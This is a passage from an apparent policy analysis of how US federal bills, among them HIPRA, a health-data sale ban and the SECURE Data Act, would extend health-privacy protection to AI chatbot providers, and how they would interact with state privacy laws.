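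Whether a state privacy law survives this draft would depend largely on how the words "targeting" and "development" are read. The My Health My Data Act doesn't target AI, though an AI provider could argue that requiring consent for training regulates how it develops a model. Utah's law on therapy-like chatbots does target AI, but it restricts selling and sharing users' conversations, which is not development. The Michigan bill would be at serious risk because it targets AI and would restrict training on chats. Rules on storage and sale would therefore probably survive more easily than rules on training. Congress could remove the doubt by explicitly exempting privacy laws.

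In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft has become law. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). After the November elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, judged that the result would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

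A general federal privacy law could also override state privacy laws. The two most serious recent attempts, in 2022 and 2024, would each have replaced most of them, though the 2024 draft made an exception for laws that protect health information. HIPAA, by contrast, lets states set stricter rules. If Congress extended HIPAA to AI providers on the same terms, a patient in Seattle would keep the right under state law to have every copy of a medical report deleted.

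### Who wants wider rules, and on what terms

Few organisations that lobby on health privacy openly defend the gap in HIPAA. They disagree mainly about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue.

Hospitals already have to follow HIPAA and oppose expanding their obligations under it. The American Hospital Association (2024) called the tracking bulletin a rule "masquerading as guidance" that had upended hospitals' ability to share health information and analyse traffic on their own websites. In a 2023 letter to Senator Bill Cassidy, the association also asked Congress to make HIPAA override stricter state laws, because differing rules add to hospitals' costs. Overriding those laws would take some protection away from patients in states like Washington, though neither of the association's positions is an argument against regulating chatbot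 companies.

The American Medical Association wants companies outside HIPAA to have privacy duties too. Under its 2020 privacy principles, people have a right to know whether a company will use their data to train algorithms, and companies should do so only with opt-in consent. Doctors have a professional interest in this because patients who fear exposure may hold back information.

The US Chamber of Commerce supports a national privacy law only if it replaces state laws. It told Congress in 2022 that it would oppose any bill with a blanket right for individuals to sue, because it expects such a right to produce abusive class actions. Forty state attorneys general from both parties have defended state laws. In May 2025 they wrote to Congress to oppose the proposed ten-year ban, arguing that it would remove existing protections without replacing them.

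In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, which it said could slow American companies in their competition with China. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also called for a legal privilege for conversations with AI, like the one for conversations with a doctor or lawyer. A privilege would keep a patient's chats out of some lawsuits, including lawsuits against OpenAI, but by itself would not limit how long the company stores a patient's blood-test report or whether it uses the report for training.

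The disputes over state laws and private lawsuits have already helped to stop one bill. In 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the full House, partly because California's leaders objected that it would weaken their state's law.

HIPRA has made progress but has little time left. The Senate health committee approved it on July 30, according to Roll Call's *CDC, public health preparedness nominees advance in Senate* (2026), and it then went to the full Senate, according to Johnson's *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee* (2026). If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, someone other than Cassidy, who wrote the bill and chairs the committee, will have to reintroduce it. Posts collected in Votewiser's *Bill Cassidy LA Republican Senator* show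 him congratulating the senator-elect who will take his seat and sharing another senator's message that Republicans had lost both chambers. The new Democratic majorities may be more willing to regulate AI companies, but they are also more likely to insist on allowing private lawsuits and keeping stricter state laws, the two terms that business groups most oppose.

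## The proposals for extending protection, compared

HIPRA would leave HIPAA's list of covered organisations unchanged and create a separate set of health-privacy rules for companies outside that list. Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2025), on November 4, 2025. The Senate health committee (HELP) then replaced the whole text, approved the new version by 22 votes to 0, and reported it to the full Senate on August 4, 2026 as the U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026). Some accounts still describe the first version, including the Senate HELP Committee's own section-by-section summary, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*.

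### Whether a general chatbot fits HIPRA's definitions

HIPRA protects "applicable health information". In the introduced bill, this means information that identifies a person, or reasonably could, and relates to their past, present or future health, their care, or payment for that care. HIPAA uses much the same words, but HIPRA's definition can include information that no health care provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse ever created or received. According to Sahha, the committee kept this extension and added precise location data that could reasonably indicate an attempt to get health care.

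This definition covers the blood-test report wherever the patient pastes it, and also a diagnosis mentioned in a request for help with a work email. It does not cover a Social Security number in a question about taxes. Whether it covers requests that only hint at an illness, such as one for low-sugar recipes, would be open to dispute, because HIPRA uses HIPAA's phrase "relates to", and HHS lost its case about hospital web pages over the meaning of that phrase.

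The bill applies to "regulated entities", which the introduced version defines as any person or company that, alone or with others, "determines the purpose and means of processing" the information. This is close to the GDPR's test for a controller. An AI provider that decides how long to keep chats and whether to train on them meets the bill's definition, even if it has never promoted its chatbot for health. The definition sets no minimum company size and doesn't require the company to know that it holds health information. If a health app sends prompts to another company's model, the app's maker is the regulated entity and the model's owner is its "service provider", which the bill also covers.

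HIPRA's definition, as introduced, excludes any "covered entity or business associate", and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are business associates of the hospitals that have signed agreements with them. Read literally, the exclusion would exempt OpenAI's consumer chatbot from HIPRA if the company had a contract with a single hospital. A court would probably reject this reading, since HIPAA defines a business associate by its work for a particular covered entity, but a company could still argue for it. Congress could prevent that argument by adding a few words, as in the June bill on selling health data, which exempts a data broker only when the broker is "acting in its capacity as a business associate or covered entity".

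The definition is also too wide in that it includes individuals and, unlike the GDPR, has no exception for household activities. A daughter who keeps a spreadsheet of her mother's medicines would technically be a regulated entity until HHS exempted her.

### What the committee added

The introduced bill mostly listed topics on which HHS had to write rules. The reported version sets some limits itself but still leaves most of the detail to HHS. Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) explains that companies could not collect, process or keep health information beyond what is reasonably necessary. The exceptions include completing a transaction the person asked for, complying with the law, preventing fraud, and research that an ethics board oversees. People could also have their information deleted within 30 days of asking, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Health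 Information Privacy Reform Act Advanced by HELP Committee* (2026). HIPAA has neither a storage limit nor a right to deletion. A patient who regretted pasting in the blood-test report would have a legal right to roughly what OpenAI's policy offers now.

A company would need a person's written authorisation, which the person could later revoke, to sell, license or transfer their health information or use it for marketing. HHS would have to permit some uses without authorisation, including those that fit people's reasonable expectations. The HIPAA Journal quotes Cassidy as saying the bill ensures that Americans' data is "only collected and used with their consent", which overstates the protection.

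Under the bill, Sahha reports, HHS would have a year from enactment to write regulations applying the minimum necessary standard to health information that companies use to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" an AI model. The bill itself does not specify whether a company may train a model on the report. HHS would have to review the regulations at least every three years. The bill as introduced provided only for nonbinding guidance.

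HIPAA's minimum necessary standard limits how much information a company may use for a purpose, but does not determine whether the purpose is allowed. If HHS treated improving a model as a permitted use, the standard might only require the company to remove the patient's name and insurance number first. If HHS instead required authorisation for training, the company would need the patient's signature.

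The general limit on processing may matter more. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that a necessity rule can effectively prohibit training on consumers' health data if regulators read it narrowly or it has no exception for product improvement. Alston & Bird's examples of HIPRA's exceptions do not include product improvement. That favours the stricter reading, but AI companies would certainly press HHS for a looser one.

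Sahha points out that the word "operate" extends the AI regulations to a chatbot's ordinary answers. HIPAA's minimum necessary rule has an exception for treatment, because a doctor often needs the patient's wider history to interpret one result. If HHS gave chatbots no similar exception, a provider might have to withhold last year's blood test from the model when the patient asked about this year's, which would make the answer worse.

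Government agencies could get health information from a company only through a warrant, subpoena, court order or other compulsory process. HIPAA is looser because it lets hospitals voluntarily give police some information, for example to warn of a serious and imminent threat. The wording Sahha quotes has no exception for emergencies, so an AI provider whose user described a plan for suicide might be unable to tell the police unless another provision allowed it. The restriction covers only transfers to government, so a former spouse's subpoena in a divorce case would fall under whatever rules HHS wrote for court proceedings.

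The committee made it harder for companies to avoid the rules by de-identifying data. HIPAA's Safe Harbor method would no longer be enough. A company would need at least an Expert Determination, which would be hard to get for years of chats from one account. The bill would also ban re-identification, with civil penalties.

Another change would stop HHS from permitting disclosures made to investigate or punish people for seeking or providing health care. It resembles the reproductive-health rule that Judge Kacsmaryk struck down, but Congress itself would set the limit.

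### What the committee removed, and when the rest would apply

As introduced, the bill would have required any company that received records through a patient's HIPAA right of access to warn the patient, in plain language, that HIPAA would no longer protect the records. Makers of devices and apps that generate wellness data, such as step counts, would have had to give a similar warning and let users opt out. The committee removed both requirements, along with a study on paying patients for research data.

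Sahha calls the removal of the wellness notice the most consequential change for makers of consumer health products, because the notice was the only duty to consumers that did not depend on HHS writing a rule. The loss is real but probably modest. Once HHS's new standards applied, a notice that HIPAA does not protect the data would be accurate, but users would learn little from it about the protection they had. The notice would have been most useful in the years before those standards took effect.

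HHS would have 18 months after enactment to issue the bill's main standards. If the bill became law at the end of this Congress, they would be due around July 2028, about a year after hospitals must begin sending records to patients' apps for free. HHS often misses such deadlines. Paubox's *Senate committee advances privacy bill for non-HIPAA health data* (2026) notes that comparable rules have taken two years or longer to go from proposal to final version.

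HHS and the FTC would share enforcement and agree within 180 days on who takes the lead, so that a company does not pay twice for the same conduct. The bill as introduced applied HIPAA's penalty scale, whose yearly caps are small for a large AI provider. Individuals could not sue under the federal law, but stricter state laws would remain in force, so a patient in Seattle could still sue under Washington's act.

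The Senate placed HIPRA on its calendar on August 4, the last action listed in the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*. The bill lapses unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The Senate could pass it quickly by unanimous consent, as Greig reported it did with Cassidy's hospital cybersecurity bill this autumn. But a single senator can block that route, and the House would still have to act within a few weeks.

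The Center for Democracy and Technology, which has long pressed for such a law, said the bill "closes a long-standing gap" (Center for Democracy & Technology (2026)). Paubox reports that the group also thought the bill didn't go far enough. The American Medical Informatics Association, whose members work on health data systems, supports the bill too. It asks in *Health Information Privacy Modernization* that the rules fit existing record systems and not create barriers to patients' access to their own information.

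That concern applies to the introduced bill's section on sending records to third parties. Under that section, a hospital could have required the company receiving the blood-test report to pay in advance and to accept the limits in the patient's request as legally binding. The second condition would be a useful protection, because the patient's limits would still apply after the hospital sent the report. But the fee works against HHS's November rule, which makes the same transfer free when it goes through a personal health application.

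### Making AI providers part of HIPAA

Congress could instead add AI providers to HIPAA's covered entities. The company holding the blood-test report would then have to secure it, give the patient a copy on request and report breaches, and it could not sell the report without written authorisation. Another advantage is that lawyers already understand HIPAA's two decades of rules and court decisions. But HIPAA would still let the company keep the report indefinitely, refuse to delete it and perhaps train on it as part of its operations.

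Congress would have to decide which parts of an AI provider the law would cover. A provider might declare itself a hybrid entity, as a university with a hospital can, and put its medical-records feature in the health component but leave its ordinary chatbot outside. A patient who pasted a medical report into that chatbot would then gain no protection from the change.

Making AI providers business associates is harder still, because business associates work for covered entities, and someone using a chatbot at home is not one. Congress could create a new category of contractor that works for the patient and follows the patient's instructions instead of a hospital's contract. The company could then use the report only as the patient directed, which is a stricter rule than HIPAA sets for hospitals. Even if Congress added this category to HIPAA, it would effectively be a new law.

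### Banning the sale of health data

Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced the *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026* in the House on June 25, and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate bill of the same name on July 13. Warren wanted to ensure that health data people enter into AI systems "isn't exploited by the highest bidder", according to her office's *Warren, Scanlon to Renew Fight To Block Greedy Data Brokers*. The sponsors were also responding to brokers who had sold the locations of people visiting abortion clinics.

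The bill defines health data more helpfully than HIPRA does, because it includes any search or inquiry about health information, "including through prompts or other information entered into an artificial intelligence system". A question about dialysis counts as health data whether the user is a patient, a patient's daughter or a researcher, so the bill avoids the dispute that HHS lost over hospital web pages.

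The ban would forbid data brokers to sell or transfer health and location data, and forbid anyone else to sell or transfer such data to a broker. The House text does not mention collection, although Warren's office says the bill would also ban brokers from collecting such data. A broker is a company that sells data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. OpenAI collects prompts directly from its users, so selling them would not make it a broker. The bill would stop OpenAI from selling the blood-test report to a broker without the patient's authorisation, but would not stop it from selling the report directly to a drug maker for that company's own advertising.

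The bill would not regulate how AI providers store users' conversations or train on them. It might stop a bankrupt chatbot company from selling those conversations to a firm that planned to resell them, but probably not from selling them to another chatbot company.

Its enforcement is much stronger than HIPRA's. The FTC, state attorneys general and individuals could all sue, and a court could order deletion. An individual would only need to show that a violation threatened their interests. The FTC would get $1 billion to spend by September 2035. Penalties could reach 15% of the yearly revenue of the company's ultimate parent. Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI, since annulled, was 1.58% of the company's 2023 revenue. A 15% penalty on that revenue would have been about €142 million.

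All the sponsors and cosponsors are Democrats except Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them. An earlier version, which Warren and several allies introduced in June 2022, did not become law. Because the ban singles out brokers and exempts news publishers, it would also invite a free-speech challenge based on *Sorrell*.

### A general federal privacy law

The main general privacy bill in this Congress is the SECURE Data Act, which Republican John Joyce introduced in the House in April 2026. It would give people rights to see, correct, delete and transfer their personal data, and to opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. According to Bateman (2026), the FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, individuals could not sue, and companies would have 45 days to fix a violation before facing action. That grace period suits violations such as a missing privacy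 notice, but it is a poor fit for unlawful training, because a company cannot reliably remove a user's blood-test report from a model in 45 days.

The bill is like a mild version of the GDPR. K&L Gates' *Is America Finally Getting a National Data Privacy Law?* (2026) explains that companies could collect only what is reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose. An AI provider could list training among those purposes and then argue that it needs the chats. The bill would require opt-in consent before processing sensitive data, but the health data it counts as sensitive is a "health diagnosis". Like Virginia's law, it may therefore miss a normal cholesterol reading. A chatbot's answer that the patient's blood sugar suggests diabetes comes closer to a diagnosis, though a company could argue that a chatbot cannot diagnose anyone.

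A general law would protect some text that the health bills don't cover, such as ordinary personal data typed into a question about taxes. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *U.S. House Committee Releases SECURE Data Act* (2026), the act would cover a business only if it handles the data of more than 200,000 consumers a year and has at least $25 million in revenue, or handles the data of 100,000 and earns a quarter of its revenue from selling it. The large AI providers would easily meet these thresholds, but many small health apps would not.

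The harshest criticism of the bill concerns its effect on state laws. It would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions, and Bateman lists Washington's My Health My Data Act among those it would displace. The patient in Seattle would lose the right to sue and the requirement of opt-in consent for unnecessary uses of their data, and would get weaker rights enforced by a regulator. California's privacy agency opposes the bill partly because the bill doesn't limit how long data can be kept, according to Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky, Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026). Writing for EPIC, Fitzgerald (2026) argues in *America needs a strong privacy law. The SECURE Data Act isn’t it* that a federal law must limit the collection and use of data.

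Supporters say one standard would help companies that now face 22 different state laws. At a June hearing, committee chairman Brett Guthrie argued that the United States was competing with China to innovate, not "competing with Europe to regulate" (IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026)). The bill was still in committee in late August, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026), and it too lapses in January. Most of its provisions would take effect two years after enactment. It would leave HIPAA unchanged (Workforce Bulletin's *One Nation, One Privacy Law*), so the hospital's copy of the report would keep its existing protection.

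### Privilege and loyalty

In a July 2025 podcast interview, Sam Altman called for a legal privilege for AI conversations. He pointed out that people tell ChatGPT very personal things and that OpenAI could have to hand over those conversations in a lawsuit. The usual argument for a privilege is that some kinds of help work only if people can speak freely. The Supreme Court accepted this argument for psychotherapy in 1996, when it recognised a privilege in federal courts.

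An AI privilege could keep the blood-test report out of a divorce case, which none of the bills would reliably do. It would be less useful to a patient who sued over an injury, because people who make their own health an issue in a lawsuit usually lose the privilege for records about it. The privilege would also need exceptions, such as the existing one for clients who seek a lawyer's help to commit a crime. It would have to belong to the user, not the company, so that someone harmed by a chatbot's advice could use the conversation as evidence.

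A privilege normally protects confidential conversations, but the judge in *Heppner* found that Claude's terms ruled out confidentiality. If Congress granted a privilege without limiting training and disclosure, courts would have to treat a conversation as secret even while the company used it for other purposes. Doctors' privilege comes with duties of confidentiality, and it would be odd to give AI providers the privilege without those duties.

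The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty, which would bar companies from designing products or using data in ways that conflict with the interests of the people who trust them. Jack Balkin's idea of information fiduciaries is similar. Senator Brian Schatz's Data Care Act, first introduced in 2018, would impose duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services.

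Selling the blood-test report to a life insurer would clearly be disloyal to the patient, while explaining it would not. Training on it is a harder case because the patient may benefit from a better model but takes on a small risk of exposure for the company's profit. A loyalty rule can adapt to uses that lawmakers did not foresee, which matters because the field changes fast, but nobody would know what it meant for training until a court or regulator decided. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more fundamental objection in 2019, that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders and a company whose profits depend on using people's data cannot easily serve both shareholders and users. A statute could put users first, but judges would then have to enforce that against the company's whole business model.

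### Company promises

Without a new law, AI companies' own commitments remain the main protection in much of the country. A company can make such a commitment within days and fit it to its own product, and no court can strike it down for exceeding an agency's powers. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that some AI companies promise to protect health data to HIPAA's standard, though the law does not require them to.

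Those promises could also affect the rules HHS writes under HIPRA. If most companies kept medical records separate and did not train on them, HHS could more easily find that people reasonably expect this. HHS might instead find that training met users' expectations if companies had first taught them to expect it. Companies therefore have a reason to weaken their promises before HHS writes the rules. OpenAI weakened its own in November, though there is no evidence that HIPRA was the reason.

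The table compares the designs. HIPRA's entry is for the reported version.

| Design | Whom it binds | Which text | Storage | Training | Sale | Court access | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPRA | Companies outside HIPAA that decide how to use health information | Identifiable health information | As long as reasonably necessary; deletion within 30 days of a request | Depends on HHS's rules | Written authorisation | Agencies need legal process; HHS sets rules for private lawsuits | HHS and FTC |
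| Extending HIPAA | AI providers that Congress names | Identifiable health information | No limit; no right to deletion | Allowed if it counts as operations | Written authorisation | Under HIPAA's existing conditions | HHS and state attorneys general |
| Sale ban | Data brokers and anyone supplying them | Health and location data, including prompts | No limit | No limit | None by or to brokers without authorisation | No change | FTC, state attorneys general and individuals |
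| SECURE Data Act | Businesses above a size threshold | Most personal data | No set limit; deletion on request | Consent for a "health diagnosis"; otherwise a disclosed purpose | Users can opt out | No change | FTC and state attorneys general |
| AI privilege | Courts and litigants | Confidential conversations with AI | No limit | No limit | No limit | Mostly blocked | Judges |
| Duty of loyalty | Companies that people trust with data | Whatever people entrust to them | Depends on users' interests | Uncertain | Barred if it harms users | Little change | Depends on the statute |
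| Company promises | Companies that make them | What each promise covers | As promised | As promised | As promised | No protection | FTC and states, if a company breaks its promise |

### What users expect

The simplest argument for extending protection is that people already think they have it. Geoghegan and Winters write that people often believe HIPAA protects all health-related information. They add that people who don't trust a product with their data may avoid it, which could harm their health. According to The HIPAA Journal, Senator Maggie Hassan, HIPRA's Democratic cosponsor, argued that people should be able to use health technology "without giving up control of their personal data".

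Someone who opposes new rules could answer that the remedy for a mistaken belief is a clearer notice. A patient who has read that HIPAA does not apply and still pastes in the report has made a choice that the law usually lets adults make. The notices that HIPRA's committee removed would have served this purpose. But the interviews by Vecchione and colleagues suggest that knowing about data practices does not reliably make people more careful, and some users turn to a chatbot because they cannot afford a doctor. A warning does little to help those users, and it does not protect the mother whose diabetes appears in her child's chat.

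People's expectations are a poor guide to the details of a law. Those who want "medical confidentiality" may not know how much sharing HIPAA allows, and they seem to want chatbots to follow rules that are in some ways stricter than those for hospitals.

### Whether HIPAA is the right model

In a 2023 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, the law professors Mason Marks and Claudia Haupt argued against using HIPAA as a model. According to HealthITSecurity's *Examining Health Data Privacy, HIPAA Compliance Risks of AI Chatbots*, they believe that chatbots cannot comply with HIPAA in any meaningful way, and that "even if they could, it would not matter" because the law is outdated. They therefore argue that to ask whether a chatbot could comply is "to pose the wrong question". Congress wrote HIPAA when the main threat was someone stealing paper files. Now an AI system can infer an illness from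 text that never mentions one, and others may be able to re-identify data that a company has stripped of names.

Their claim that compliance is impossible is overstated, since AI providers now work for hospitals under HIPAA contracts and some of those products keep no prompts. The rest of the criticism is strong against a plain extension of HIPAA, which would let a company keep the blood-test report for decades. It is weaker against HIPRA, since the reported bill treats HIPAA's protections as a minimum and adds limits on storage, a right to deletion and stricter de-identification.

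Gary Hsuanyu Liu, a scholar of health-data law, doubts that HHS would use this freedom. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*, he predicts that an agency expecting lawsuits will write narrow rules and borrow heavily from HIPAA, whose rules have survived in court. HIPAA treats nearly all health information as one category, so HHS would by default give a step count the same protection as a fertility log, which reveals much more. Liu wants the law to require more of companies when the data they hold is more revealing.

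Grading protection by how much the data reveals is sensible in principle, but in a chatbot someone would have to grade every prompt, and detectors already make many mistakes just separating health information from everything else. A single strict default is easier to apply and inspect. It would protect some step counts more than they need, but that does little harm if the rule is that the company deletes old chats and asks before training on them. Grading makes more sense for a few uses with obvious dangers, such as giving reproductive or psychiatric information to the police.

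Liu's prediction about HHS is harder to answer. HIPRA leaves the most disputed questions to HHS, which has recently lost in court and has few staff to spare. Congress could reduce the risk by settling the question of training in the bill, as it has already done for government access.

### Small companies and useful answers

Ashli Watts, head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, told the June hearing that small businesses were struggling with differing state requirements. HIPRA would not relieve them, because it adds federal requirements and leaves the stricter state laws in place. It would also cover a two-person app company on the same terms as Google, unless HHS made allowances. The study by Janssen and colleagues of apps leaving Google's store after the GDPR gives this worry some support.

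Exempting small companies would exempt many of the health apps that tell users least about their data, and a small company can hold very sensitive text about many people. It would be better to base a company's duties on what data it keeps. An app that deletes each prompt after replying has no archive to secure and little to search when a user asks for deletion, so it could meet most of HIPRA's duties cheaply. HHS could also write the standards to require less paperwork from such an app.

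Strict rules might also deprive people of help, mostly those with the least access to care. Many users who ask a chatbot about a blood test have no doctor to call that evening, and a company that feared penalties could refuse to discuss the results. OpenAI did leave Europe out when it launched ChatGPT Health in January.

None of the bills forbids a chatbot to explain a blood test. HIPRA's exception for a transaction the person requested should cover the explanation, and the sale ban does not affect it. The more serious drawback is that if companies could train only on volunteers' medical chats, their models might improve more slowly at explaining results to the kinds of patients who rarely volunteer. Nobody has measured how much medical accuracy depends on training with identifiable consumer chats. Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats by default until 2025 and still sold a competitive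 chatbot, which suggests that a company can compete without training on them, at least for a time.
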